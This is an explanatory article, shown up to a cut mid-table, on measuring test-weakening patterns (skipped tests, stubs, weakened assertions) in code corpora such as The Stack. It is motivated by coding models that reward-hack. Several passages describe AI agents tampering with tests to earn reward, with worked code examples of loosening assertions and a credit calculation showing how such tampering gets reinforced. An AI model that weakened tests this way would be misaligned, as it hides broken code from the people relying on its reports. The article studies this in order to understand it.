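# Measuring how often test-weakening patterns occur in code pretraining corpora such as The Stack

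## Code corpora, tests and the reason for counting

A code pretraining corpus is a large collection of source files from which a language model first learns to predict text. Most of the files come from public repositories, which are projects shared on sites such as GitHub, and many of those repositories contain automated tests. Some contain test-weakening patterns, which is code that makes tests pass, or appear to pass, while checking less than they seem to. For example, a developer may have disabled a test, given it a check that would pass despite almost any bug, or aimed it at a function that only appears to do its job. The main reason to measure how common these patterns are is that coding models sometimes tamper with tests to make them pass.

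### What a passing test means

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with what the programmer expected. Here is one in Python, together with the function it tests:

```python
# prices.py
def total_with_tax(prices, rate):
    return round(sum(prices) * (1 + rate), 2)

# test_prices.py
from prices import total_with_tax

def test_total_with_tax():
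    assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == 18.00
```

The function adds up a list of prices and applies a tax rate. `test_total_with_tax` is a test case, meaning a single test function. A file or class that groups several test cases is a test suite. The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion. Python evaluates the expression after `assert` and raises an error if it is false. Here 10 and 5 make 15, and 20% tax brings the total to 18, so the assertion holds and a test runner (the program that executes tests, such as pytest) prints "1 passed". If the programmer had forgotten the tax and written `return sum(prices)`, the function would return 15 and the test would fail.

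So "passed" means only that the test function finished without an error. Changing the end of the assertion from `== 18.00` to `> 0` lets the version that forgets the tax pass too. Replacing the whole line with `assert True`, or with a bare `pass` (Python's instruction to do nothing), lets any version of the function pass, however wrong its arithmetic. Such tests are also a problem in practice. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, has rules for flagging `assert True`, tests whose body is just `pass`, and tests with no assertion.

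A test run can also come out clean without any change to the assertion. A marker above the test case can make pytest skip it, so the runner prints "1 skipped" and reports no failure. Or the function itself can become a stub that reads `return 18.00`, which passes this test but gives the wrong answer for nearly every other shopping basket.

### From predicting code to earning a reward

In pretraining on code, a model receives a stretch of source text and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. According to *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), the model can then do tasks such as completing a line, writing a function from a description, and suggesting unit tests for a codebase. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, trained three models of 3, 7 and 15 billion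 parameters on between 3.3 and 4.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), passing over their dataset at most five times.

This objective does not favor good tests over bad ones. If the files in the corpus that test a total often end in `> 0`, a model that predicts them well will often write `> 0`. Some research suggests that models do pick up programming habits from their training corpus. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, includes a study in which generated code matched or beat human code on robustness in 94.2% of the cases that annotators examined. The proposed explanation is that the models had learned styles of input checking from their training code. If models can learn good habits this way, they could also learn bad ones.

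After pretraining, and usually after some fine-tuning on worked examples, developers train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one such pipeline. It takes a change that developers merged into a GitHub project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and asks the model to repair it. A script runs the tests, and the reward is whether they pass or fail. Before using a task, the pipeline confirms that the script fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one.

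The trouble is that the reward depends on the test run, and a model with write access to the project may be able to change the tests. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, a study of how this behavior spreads during training, give a compact expression for the credit that each attempt receives. Leaving out a safeguard against division by zero, it is

$$a_r = \frac{q_r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $q_r$ is the reward of attempt $r$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all attempts at the same task. The expression approximates the credit rule in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

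Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at repairing `total_with_tax`. Fifteen are honest and fail, with reward 0. The sixteenth changes `== 18.00` to `> 0` and gets reward 1. The mean is then 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the tampered attempt receives a credit of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26. The formula ignores how an attempt passed. If seven honest attempts had also passed, all eight passing attempts would have received a credit of +1. A rare trick is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks that the model cannot otherwise do.

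Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to the use of proxies, with passing unit tests standing in for working code. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes it measurable. The model receives two files and may edit both. In `solution.py`, it should fill in an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and `test.py` checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if `test.py` returns True without an error. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 if the expression reaches the target by the rules of the puzzle. An attempt counts as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

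The true reward is seldom so easy to compute on real repositories, so researchers have to look for suspicious behavior instead. The Qwen Team's automated review of an internal model's training attempts flagged tampering with the test oracle (whatever decides which output counts as correct) in 3.69% of attempts and with the surrounding evaluation machinery in 8.25%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping verification steps or altering the functions that grade the work, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across the models.

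Developers can protect the score from edited tests by restoring the original tests before scoring. *Maco-RL* (2026), a November training report, describes doing this with protected test files, and also reports that models copied fixes from a project's version history. Restoring the tests does not explain why a model would try to edit them in the first place.

### Human habit or trial and error

Models may learn to weaken tests during pretraining. Human programmers skip tests that fail for tiresome reasons, leave placeholder functions behind and loosen assertions that keep breaking. A model pretrained on billions of their files has been exposed to all of these patterns, and under pressure to produce a passing run it may reproduce them because they are probable in its training corpus. Alternatively, models may learn to weaken tests by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Some of the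 many variations tried happen to alter the tests and score well, so training reinforces them. In that case, the same thing might happen to a model whose pretraining corpus contained only exemplary tests.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already produces occasionally. The pretraining corpus is a plausible influence on how often a model loosens an assertion before reinforcement learning begins, though not the only one. Khalifa and colleagues ask whether hacking arises from reinforcement learning alone or starts earlier, but the earlier stage they examine is fine-tuning on worked examples, which can include a few demonstrations of cheating. The same question applies to pretraining.

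In the Qwen figures, attempts that tampered with the test oracle passed 47.29% of the time, against 59.99% for the model's attempts overall. Tampering was therefore not associated with success in that environment, which the developers had already hardened. This is only weak evidence that the model did not learn to tamper from the reward, because it may tamper mostly on tasks it was going to fail anyway. Tampering could then raise its chances on those tasks even though the pass rate for tampered attempts is below average.

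Experiments also have not yet shown a simple relationship between how often a model hacks at the start of training and how hacking develops. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a hack that began in 0.16% of a small model's outputs still grew under training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to. Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone did not determine when hacking took over.

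The first account requires weakened tests to be present in the corpora, and presumably not vanishingly rare. Counting can test that premise, though it cannot by itself decide between the accounts. Without a count, the claim that models learned to weaken tests from people is little more than a plausible story.

### The Stack

Counting test-weakening patterns requires a corpus that outsiders can inspect. Most companies do not release their training data, and Lozhkov and colleagues point out that even several developers who publish their models' weights withhold it. The main exception for code is The Stack. Its first two versions came from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and a team at Hugging Face produced the third. A rate measured in The Stack applies directly to models trained on it, such as BigCode's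 StarCoder series, but only by analogy to commercial models with undisclosed data.

Hugging Face gives the following sizes for the three versions. A terabyte (TB) is a million megabytes.

| Version | Cutoff year | Full size | Training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 2022 | 6.4 TB | about 200 billion tokens |
| The Stack v2 | 2023 | 67.5 TB | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens |
| The Stack v3 | 2025 | 113.7 TB | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |

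The sizes in the "full size" column are not directly comparable. Version 1 kept only the permissively licensed files from the 92.36 TB its builders had stored, whereas versions 2 and 3 also include files for which no license could be found, so part of the tenfold increase after 2022 comes from the change in licensing rule. Other figures reported for the same versions may also be correct. Kocetkov and colleagues describe a first release of 3.1 TB in 30 programming languages, and BigCode's *The Stack* records the later expansion to 358 languages that produced the larger number. Lozhkov and colleagues report more than 900 billion tokens for the StarCoder2 training set, but that total includes material other than source files, such as code documentation and discussions of proposed changes.

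Version 3 is the most convenient of the three for measurement. It contains the text of its files, whereas version 2 supplied identifiers and users had to fetch the text from a separate archive. Version 3 also comes as two datasets. The raw one, `stack-v3-full`, holds code from 224 million repositories and, according to Hugging Face's official description, *The Stack v3*, keeps all near-duplicate files and has had no quality filtering. The filtered one, `stack-v3-train`, was made for training by near-deduplication (keeping one file from each group of almost identical ones) and a set of quality rules, and it covers 173 million repositories. Anyone can run the same count on both to see how the cleaning changed the rate. Version 2 allowed part of this comparison, since Lozhkov and colleagues list 784 million files in its deduplicated set and 528 million in the smaller set they trained on, over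 32 popular languages.

The newest corpus, version 3, is in one respect worse evidence of human habits. DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models* observes that a 2025 crawl of GitHub picks up substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped to write, so a weakened test in version 3 may be a model's work. Version 1 largely avoids this problem because its builders downloaded their repositories between November 2021 and June 2022, but it is older and much smaller.

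### What an estimate has to pass through

A single percentage for a corpus of this size depends on the definition, the unit of counting, the detector, the sample, the correction and the steps used to build the corpus.

The definition determines whether `> 0` in the example above counts as a weakened assertion or merely a modest one. The percentage also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a repository has 200 test cases spread over 20 files, and a developer has skipped four test cases, all in the same file. Skipped tests then affect 2% of its test cases and 5% of its test files, and a count of repositories would include the whole project as affected. All three figures are correct, so a rate without its unit is close to meaningless.

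The detector is the program or model that labels each piece of code, since nobody can read billions of files by hand. Most studies will need a sample for the same reason. Test cases from one repository tend to resemble each other, so a thousand from a single project carry less information than a thousand from different projects. The correction is necessary because detectors make mistakes, and when a pattern is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean test cases will produce a rate of about 1% for a corpus that contains no weakened tests.

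License selection, near-deduplication and quality filters all remove files from a corpus before a model trains on it, and there is no reason to expect them to remove weak and strong tests in equal proportion. A weakened test copied into a thousand repositories can appear a thousand times in the raw release but only once, or not at all, in the training data.

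## Which patterns count as weakening a test

Test-weakening patterns fall into three families. Skipped tests never run, stubbed implementations stand in for real code without doing its work, and weakened assertions accept results they should reject.

### Skipped tests

A skipped test is a test case that is present in the repository but switched off. Usually a marker above the test does this. Here is the earlier tax test switched off in pytest, in JUnit (a test framework for Java) and in Jest (one for JavaScript):

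```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails since the tax change")
def test_total_with_tax():
    assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == 18.00
```

```java
@Disabled("fails since the tax change")
@Test
void totalWithTax() {
    assertEquals(18.00, Prices.totalWithTax(basket, 0.20), 0.001);
}
```

```javascript
it.skip('adds tax', () => {
  expect(totalWithTax([10, 5], 0.2)).toBe(18);
});
```

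Older Java code skips tests with `@Ignore`, from JUnit 4, and newer code uses `@Disabled`. According to Jest's *Globals*, `xit` and `xtest` mean the same as `it.skip`. A marker can also be conditional. For example, `@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32")` skips a test only on Windows.

Some skipped tests have no skip marker. Jest's `test.only` is easy to overlook because it marks the test that runs and silently disables the others in the file. The *jest/no-disabled-tests* rule in eslint-plugin-jest, an automated checker for Jest code, flags tests that have a name but no body and tests that call `pending()`. Developers can also comment tests out. A companion rule, *jest/no-commented-out-tests*, looks for these by searching comments for text such as `it(` or `describe(`, which its documentation describes as fuzzy matching.

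Other skips are set outside the test file. pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* describes an option, `--ignore=path`, that leaves out whole files or directories. A Java project can exclude test classes in `pom.xml`, the settings file of the build tool Maven. The Apache Maven documentation recommends exclusion as "one of the best workarounds" when failing tests stop a build.

A visible marker on a test can depend on code in another file, so someone reading one file at a time cannot tell what it does. In an example from pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*, one module defines a conditional skip called `minversion` and another imports it, so the second file shows only `@minversion` above the test. JUnit's *Conditional Test Execution* describes how Java developers can likewise define their own annotation, such as `@TestOnMac`, or point to a condition in another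 class.

### Stubbed implementations

A stubbed implementation is a function whose body does not do the work its name promises. Typically the body is empty, returns a fixed value or raises an error:

```python
def total_with_tax(prices, rate):
    pass                          # returns None

def total_with_tax(prices, rate):
    return 18.00                  # returns what the test expects

def total_with_tax(prices, rate):
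    raise NotImplementedError     # stops any test that calls it
```

```java
double totalWithTax(List<Double> prices, double rate) {
    return 18.00;   // or: throw new UnsupportedOperationException();
}
```

```javascript
function totalWithTax(prices, rate) {
  return 18;        // or: throw new Error('not implemented');
}
```

None of these functions calculates anything, but only the one that returns a fixed value passes the tax test. The one that raises an error fails immediately, with a message that explains why, and the empty one fails because `None` does not equal 18. So counting every stub as test weakening would be a mistake, and a stub that raises an error is close to the opposite. An empty body is a problem, though, when the function is supposed to save a file or send a receipt and the test checks only that the call returns.

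A stub that returns a hard-coded value weakens a test only if the test expects that value, and the stub and the test are usually in different files. `return 18.00` in `prices.py` looks odd, but only `test_prices.py` shows that 18.00 is the expected answer. Many functions return a constant for good reasons. For example, a method called `supports_refunds` may never need to return anything but `False`. Test code also contains deliberate stand-ins, known as test doubles, such as a fake payment service that approves every card.

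### Weakened assertions

A weakened assertion passes on wrong behavior because it is always true, too loose or never reached. A test with no assertion at all belongs to the same family. In Python the main forms look like this:

```python
def test_always_true():
    assert True

def test_wide_tolerance():
    assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == pytest.approx(18.00, abs=5)

def test_swallowed_failure():
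    try:
        assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == 18.00
    except Exception:
        pass

def test_no_assertion():
    total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20)
```

The version that forgets the tax passes all four. Its answer, 15, is within 5 of 18, and in `test_swallowed_failure` the `except` clause catches the failed assertion and discards it. The Java and JavaScript forms are similar:

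```java
assertTrue(true);
assertEquals(18.00, Prices.totalWithTax(basket, 0.20), 5.0);  // tolerance of 5
```

```javascript
expect(true).toBe(true);
expect(totalWithTax([10, 5], 0.2)).toBeGreaterThan(0);
```

Detecting swallowed failures requires different rules for different languages. A failed assertion in Python is a kind of `Exception`, so `except Exception` catches it, but a failed JUnit assertion is a Java `Error`, which `catch (Exception e)` does not catch. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, a catalog of automated checks, therefore has a rule against assertions inside a `try` block that catches an `Error`. A detector translated line by line from Python to Java would flag many harmless tests.

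Some always-true assertions are accidental. Python treats any non-empty tuple (a bracketed group of values) as true, so `assert (foo, bar)` can never fail, as Datadog's *Avoid invalid assert* points out. A programmer creates such a tuple by putting brackets around a condition and its error message, as in `assert (total == 18.00, "wrong total")`. Pylint, another Python checker, has a rule for the equivalent mistake in the `unittest` framework, *redundant-unittest-assert / W1503*, which gives the example `self.assertTrue("foo")`.

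### The edit and what remains of it

"Weakening" is a word for a change, and the change can have an exact definition. Let $A(t)$ be the set of programs that pass test $t$. Replacing $t$ with $t'$ weakens the test if

$$A(t) \subset A(t')$$

and at least one of the newly accepted programs is wrong. Changing `== 18.00` to `> 0` meets this definition: everything that passed before still passes, and so does the program that forgets the tax. Skipping the test is the extreme case, in which $A(t')$ contains every program.

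The condition about wrong programs is needed because loosening a test sometimes repairs it. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false because of how computers store fractions, so a test that demands exact equality can reject a correct program. Adding a tiny tolerance lets correct programs pass and almost no wrong ones.

A code corpus mostly contains one version of each file, so it includes $t'$ without $t$. The file would look the same whether a developer loosened an exact check to `> 0` because it kept breaking or wrote `> 0` from the start.

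The crudest patterns often seem to have been empty from the start, rather than weakened later. The documentation of *no-constant-assertions*, a rule in a small checker for JavaScript tests, attributes checks like `expect(true).toBe(true)` to temporary experiments, copy-and-paste mistakes, and scaffolding that nobody connected to the real code. In *Assert statements in test files should be analyzed*, a post on SonarSource's forum, a user describes finding comparisons in the tests of a very large project where the developer had forgotten the word `assert`. Python evaluated each comparison and discarded the result, so the tests passed even if the comparison was false, though nobody had weakened them. These anecdotes give no proportions, but they show that not every empty check was once a full one.

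Occasionally a file preserves a trace of the edit that weakened a test. A commented-out `== 18.00` just above a live `> 0` is fairly strong evidence, and so is a dated or numbered reason, such as "Disabled until bug #42 has been resolved" in JUnit's *Disabling Tests*. Deleting a test leaves no trace in the file, so counts based on a snapshot miss it.

A corpus can therefore show only the share of test cases that would let wrong programs pass in one of the ways above. This share is reasonable to measure because pretraining on such files exposes a model to the loose checks, not to any edits that produced them. It should not be quoted as the rate at which programmers weaken their tests.

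### Skips for good reasons

A test of the Windows registry cannot pass on Linux, so skipping it there does not weaken the test suite. Skips of this kind are common enough to distort a count of weakened tests. In *How and Why Developers Implement OS-Specific Tests*, Job and Hora searched the tests of 100 popular Python projects for code that identifies the operating system, and found it in 56 projects. They counted 1,075 such checks, with 372 inside test code and 703 in markers, 637 of which were pytest's `skipif`.

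Job and Hora then read the reasons developers gave in the 703 markers and could classify 426 of them. In 29.58% of these, the test needed a library, tool or other resource that the system lacked. In 18.08%, Python's standard library did not support the operation on that system, and in 11.74%, the system used a different convention for file paths. Most of these look like sound reasons for a skip, although Job and Hora note that developers could fix some of the path problems with code that works on every system. In another 13.85% (59 markers), developers gave flakiness as the reason, meaning that the test passes or fails unpredictably. Skipping a flaky test weakens it, at least on that system, because the feature should work there and the developer has stopped checking it.

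The remaining 277 messages were too generic or unclear to classify. A study that counted only the 59 flaky tests would classify 8.4% of the 703 markers as test weakening, while one that also counted the 277 unclear ones would classify 47.8%. A larger sample would not narrow that gap, because the markers lack the information needed to classify them. A third label is therefore necessary for unclear cases, since a yes-or-no choice would hide this uncertainty.

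The effect of a conditional skip also depends on where the project runs its tests. Job and Hora found that 48 of the 56 projects had set up tests on GitHub Actions, a service that runs them automatically. Thirty of the 48 covered Linux, Windows and macOS, so a test skipped only on Linux still runs on the other two. Five covered a single system, so a test skipped on that system may never run automatically.

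Job and Hora counted 62 skips inside the test code. Some were a plain `return` before the first check, which ends the test without an error, so the runner reports a pass rather than a skip. They also found 51 tests that can pass even when some or all of their assertions never run.

### Expected failures

pytest's `xfail` marker resembles a skip but works differently. A developer uses a skip for a test that should run only under certain conditions, and `xfail` for a test that should pass and currently does not, for example because of a known bug. pytest normally still runs the test. It reports XFAIL if the test fails and XPASS if it unexpectedly passes.

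Suppose a shop wants half-cents rounded up:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="bug 110: half-cents round down")
def test_half_cent():
    assert total_with_tax([2.50], 0.05) == 2.63
```

The exact total is 2.625, but Python's `round` returns 2.62, so the test fails as expected. With `strict=True`, the suite fails if this test passes. Whoever fixes the bug then has to remove the marker, which leaves a working test. Jest's `test.failing` behaves the same way.

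*How and why I use pytest's xfail*, a blog post, argues for this use and against the unconditional skip, on the grounds that a test is dead code if nobody runs it and nobody intends to change the software to make it pass. The post allows exceptions, such as a flaky test whose exact conditions for failing would take too long to work out. It also concedes that a strict `xfail` shows only that a test fails, not why. In its example, a test meant to record a bug with negative numbers contains a mistyped variable name, so it keeps failing after someone fixes the bug.

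Other uses of `xfail` are much weaker. The marker is not strict by default, so the suite passes whether the marked test passes or fails. With `run=False`, pytest does not run the test, so the marker is effectively a skip. Calling `pytest.xfail()` inside a test stops the test immediately.

By the set definition, an ordinary non-strict `xfail` accepts every program, exactly as a skip does. The case for leaving it out of the count therefore has to rest on the other part of the definition, that the suite checks less than it *seems* to. An `xfail` marker with a bug number makes the missing check obvious, but so does `@Disabled("Disabled until bug #42 has been resolved")`. The remaining difference is that pytest keeps running the `xfail` test and will report when the bug is gone, whereas a disabled test can stay off for years after the reason for disabling it has expired. That seems barely enough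 to treat the two differently, and anyone who disagrees should be able to add expected failures back in. The choice makes little difference for tests tied to an operating system, since only 6 of Job and Hora's 703 markers were `xfail`. Known bugs are a more natural use for `xfail`, so its share there could well be higher.

### Abstract methods and smoke tests

An abstract method is one that a class declares but leaves to its subclasses to implement. In Python its body is often `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError`, so it can look the same as an unfinished stub. The `@abstractmethod` decorator marks a method as abstract, but many base classes omit it and just raise the error. In that case, only a subclass that implements the method, possibly in another file, shows that it is abstract and not a stub. Raising the error does not weaken a test in either case.

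A smoke test runs some code to see whether it crashes. According to SonarSource's rule against tests without assertions, such a test ensures only that no exceptions occur. It would still catch a version of `total_with_tax` that crashes on an empty basket. The test is misleading if it is called `test_total_with_tax`, because it doesn't check the total, but not if it is called `test_does_not_crash`.

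The count also depends on what a tool recognizes as an assertion. Kordas (2015), in *S2699*, reported that SonarSource's rule produced 10,000 violations in a single project as soon as he switched it on. The rule did not yet recognize AssertJ, a popular assertion library. Gohlke (2015), in *False Positive*, complained about a flagged test whose annotation read `@Test(expected = NullPointerException.class)`. That annotation was itself the check, because the test fails unless the code raises that error. SonarSource now recognizes AssertJ and lets users add their own assertion methods. JetBrains offers a similar check with an option to exempt tests that declare exceptions. Such changes can alter the count enormously without making any test stronger or weaker.

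### Tampering by coding agents

Researchers who study reward hacking define their categories by what an agent does. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, test-oracle tampering includes changes to tests, assertions, skips and expected outputs. Its reviewers had a record of every command and edit, so they could label acts. A static corpus shows much less:

| What the agent does | What a snapshot of the files can show |
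|---|---|
| Adds a skip or `xfail` | The marker and any stated reason, but not when it arrived or what it was meant to achieve |
| Weakens an assertion | Only assertions that are weak on their face, such as `assert True` |
| Replaces a stored expected output | Nothing, because the new value looks like any other |

Replacing an expected output is not weakening as the formula defines it. If an agent changes `== 18.00` to `== 15.00`, the new test accepts the program that forgets the tax and rejects the correct one, so neither test's set of accepted programs contains the other's.

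The Qwen category is also broader than weakening because it includes adding tests, which does not make a suite weaker. In its published example, an agent noted an instruction to leave the tests alone, then created a new test file in the Django web framework to reproduce a bug. The 3.69% of attempts in this category is therefore not comparable with any percentage of test cases in a corpus, even apart from the difference in units.

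Two neighboring categories overlap with the patterns here. Evaluation-harness tampering includes edits to settings files such as `pytest.ini` and to the selection of tests, and some of the results can be found in a corpus that keeps those files. In the example given, an agent plans to add a marker that skips tests on certain versions of a software toolkit. The Qwen Team warns that such changes need to be separated from legitimate compatibility rules, which is the same problem Job and Hora faced. Visible-test overfitting, which the reviewers found in 30% of attempts, includes code that branches on the inputs of a known test. A line such as `if prices == [10.00, 5.00]: return 18.00` is a stubbed implementation, and it can be detected in a corpus that also contains the test.

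Code that counts as tampering in an agent's work can be good practice in a person's. An agent that adds a well-worded `xfail` to the test it was supposed to make pass has cheated. In a corpus, that marker would be indistinguishable from one a maintainer added to record a bug.

### A codebook

The codebook, a set of written rules for how people and programs label examples, follows from the cases above. Each pattern keeps its own label, and "cannot tell from the file" is a separate answer from "no".

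| Pattern | Count it if | Leave it out if | Cannot tell from the file if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional skip (`skip`, `@Ignore`, `@Disabled`, `it.skip`) | A marker switches the test off everywhere, with or without a reason | The marker is sample text, as in the tests of a test runner | Another file defines the marker |
| Conditional skip (`skipif`, `@DisabledOnOs`) | The reason is that the test fails or is flaky where it should work | The test needs a system, version or resource that the condition looks for | The reason is missing or vague |
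| Expected failure (`xfail`, `test.failing`) | The marker or call stops the test from running to its end | The test runs and the reason names a bug or missing feature | There is no reason |
| Commented-out test | The comment contains a whole test case, with a name and a body | The comment is a usage example | Only fragments remain |
| Exclusion by a setting or `test.only` | The setting switches off a test that exists in the repository | Another setting runs the same test separately | The settings file is not in the corpus |
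| Stubbed implementation | An empty body or fixed value satisfies a test of that function | The method is abstract, the body raises an error, or the function is a test double | No test of the function is available |
| Always-true assertion | The result does not depend on the code under test | It marks a branch that another check guards, as after an expected error | The value comes from another file |
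| Loose assertion | The file shows that a stricter value was known, for example in a comment | The tolerance only allows for rounding or randomness | Nothing shows whether anyone intended a stricter check |
| Swallowed failure | A handler catches the failed assertion and ignores it | The handler raises the error again or cannot catch it | The handler calls a function in another file |
| No assertion | The name promises a particular result and the body checks none | The name promises only that the code runs, or an annotation names the expected error | The body calls a helper that may contain the assertion |

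This settles the status of `> 0` from the tax example, though perhaps not satisfyingly. On its own it goes under "cannot tell".

The rules make a large difference even in one file. This one has eight live test cases and one in a comment:

```python
# test_prices.py
import sys
import pytest
from prices import total_with_tax, rate_from_registry

def test_total():
    assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == 18.00

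@pytest.mark.skip
def test_empty_basket():
    assert total_with_tax([], 0.20) == 0

@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform != "win32", reason="reads the Windows registry")
def test_registry_rate():
    assert rate_from_registry() == 0.20

@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="bug 110: half-cents round down")
def test_half_cent():
    assert total_with_tax([2.50], 0.05) == 2.63

def test_large_basket():
    assert total_with_tax([1.00] * 1000, 0.20) > 0

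def test_does_not_crash_on_free_items():
    total_with_tax([0.00, 0.00], 0.20)

def test_rate_is_applied():
    assert True

def test_zero_rate():
    try:
        assert total_with_tax([10.00], 0) == 10.00
    except Exception:
        pass

# def test_discount():
#     assert total_with_tax([10.00, -2.00], 0.20) == 9.60
```

A narrow rule would count only unexplained skips and assertions on a constant. The skip criterion has a precedent in SonarSource, which flags a disabled Java test only if no comment explains it. A broad rule would count assertions on a constant, every skip or `xfail` marker, every commented-out test, every comparison looser than equality, every swallowed failure and every test without an assertion.

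| Test case | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_total` | no | no | no |
| `test_empty_basket` | yes | yes | yes |
| `test_registry_rate` | no | yes | no |
| `test_half_cent` | no | yes | no |
| `test_large_basket` | no | yes | cannot tell |
| `test_does_not_crash_on_free_items` | no | yes | no |
| `test_rate_is_applied` | yes | yes | yes |
| `test_zero_rate` | no | yes | yes |
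| `test_discount` (in a comment) | not a test case | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **8 of 9 (89%)** | **4 of 9 (44%), 1 unclear** |

A program that reads only live code never finds `test_discount`, so the denominator changes too. The file has far more of these patterns than a typical file would, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how common they are. But the narrow and broad rules are both defensible readings of "weakened test", and their results differ by a factor of more than three on the same nine functions. If a study publishes a separate count for each pattern, along with the number of cases it could not decide, a reader with a different view of smoke tests or expected failures can work out another total.

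## What has been counted so far, and out of what total

No published study appears to have counted skipped tests, stubbed implementations or weakened assertions in any version of The Stack. Audits of the corpus have looked at other problems. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) covers security vulnerabilities and licensing in version 2, and *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) covers benchmark problems that leaked into StarCoder's training files. The number of tests in the corpus also seems to be unpublished. For each file in version 3, Hugging Face lists a path, a language, a near-duplicate group and whether the file looks machine-generated or copied from a third party, but no field marks tests. Anyone who wants a percentage therefore has to count the total as well as the test-weakening patterns.

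*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports that, of 261,566 test cases written by a Qwen3 model, 166 (0.06%) contained a trivial `assert True` and 18,828 (7.20%) had no assertion. Equivalent figures for the tests in the model's pretraining corpus are missing. The nearest measurements come from software engineering researchers, who studied tests in fairly small sets of well-known projects for reasons unrelated to language models.

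### Empty tests in Python

Software engineers use the term "test smell" for a sign of poor design in a test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PyNose*, built a tool of that name that looks for 18 smells in Python tests. Four of them overlap with test-weakening patterns:

| Smell | PyNose's rule | Nearest pattern in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | The test case has the `@unittest.skip` decorator | Unconditional skip |
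| Empty Test | The test case has no executable statement | No assertion |
| Redundant Assertion | An assertion compares a value with itself or checks a constant, as in `assertTrue(True)` | Always-true assertion |
| Unknown Test | The test case has no assertion | No assertion |

Every empty test is therefore also an unknown test. The tool reads only test suites written for `unittest`, the framework that comes with Python, so it would miss every Python test shown so far in this text, since they all use pytest's style. Its rule for ignored tests does not mention conditional skips. Its rule for unknown tests is broader than the codebook, because it flags a legitimate smoke test called `test_does_not_crash`.

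A fifth smell, Exception Handling, covers any test that contains `try`/`except` or `raise`. Wang and colleagues found it in 8.6% of test suites and 64.9% of projects. This rule would cover most swallowed failures but also a lot of harmless code, so 8.6% is a rough upper limit on the share of test suites in these projects that contain swallowed failures.

To check PyNose, three of the researchers hand-labeled the tests in eight other projects, which had 37 test files containing 73 suites and 468 test cases. PyNose found all three suites with an ignored test, both with a redundant assertion and the only one with an empty test, with no false positives for those smells. It also found all ten suites with an unknown test, plus two false positives in which the assertion came from pytest. The perfect scores rest on only three, two and one examples, far too few to establish an error rate.

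Wang and colleagues then ran PyNose on 450 projects and found `unittest` tests in 248 of them. Those projects contained 9,158 test files, 16,681 suites and 96,736 test cases. PyNose found at least one smell in 98% of those projects and 84% of the suites, but this has little to do with weakened tests. One of the most common smells, Magic Number Test, is an assertion with a number written directly into it. If someone rewrote the tax test for `unittest`, PyNose would flag it for containing `18.00`, even though it is a good test.

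Empty tests occurred in 0.7% of suites (about 117) and 17.7% of projects (about 44), so the reported rate differs by a factor of 25 depending on whether suites or projects are counted. The rate per test case is probably lower still. Each affected suite has at least one empty test case, so there were at least 117 of them, or 0.12% of all test cases, and more if some suites contained several.

There is no fixed factor for converting one rate into the other. The projects had 67 suites on average. If each had exactly 67, and each suite had an independent 0.7% chance of containing an empty test, then

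$$1 - (1 - 0.007)^{67} \approx 0.38$$

so 38% of projects would have had at least one. The actual figure was less than half of that. Project sizes ranged from a single suite to 870, so many projects had few chances to contain an empty test, and empty tests may also cluster in certain projects.

### Other smells, and the same smells in C#

Fushihara, Aman and colleagues (2023), in *A Trend Analysis of Test Smells in Python Test Code*, ran PyNose on 100 Python projects and reported results for all four smells. They gave each smell as a share of all the smells they found, which is awkward because a project could halve its share of empty tests by adding magic numbers. They also ran the tool on every saved version of each project and found smells at some point in 76 projects, so their data show how many projects had ever contained each smell.

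Paul, Akanda and colleagues (2024), in *xNose*, built a similar tool for C# tests that use the xUnit framework. They ran it on 200 repositories containing 394 test projects, which are separately compiled bundles of tests. They found 149,369 test cases in 7,159 suites across 310 of the projects.

| Smell | Python: share of all smells found (Fushihara and colleagues) | Python: projects that ever had it (Fushihara and colleagues) | C#: test suites (Paul and colleagues) | C#: test projects (Paul and colleagues) |
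|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | 0.9% | 32.9% | 7.26% | 9.81% |
| Empty Test | 0.2% | 46.1% | 16.83% | 4.84% |
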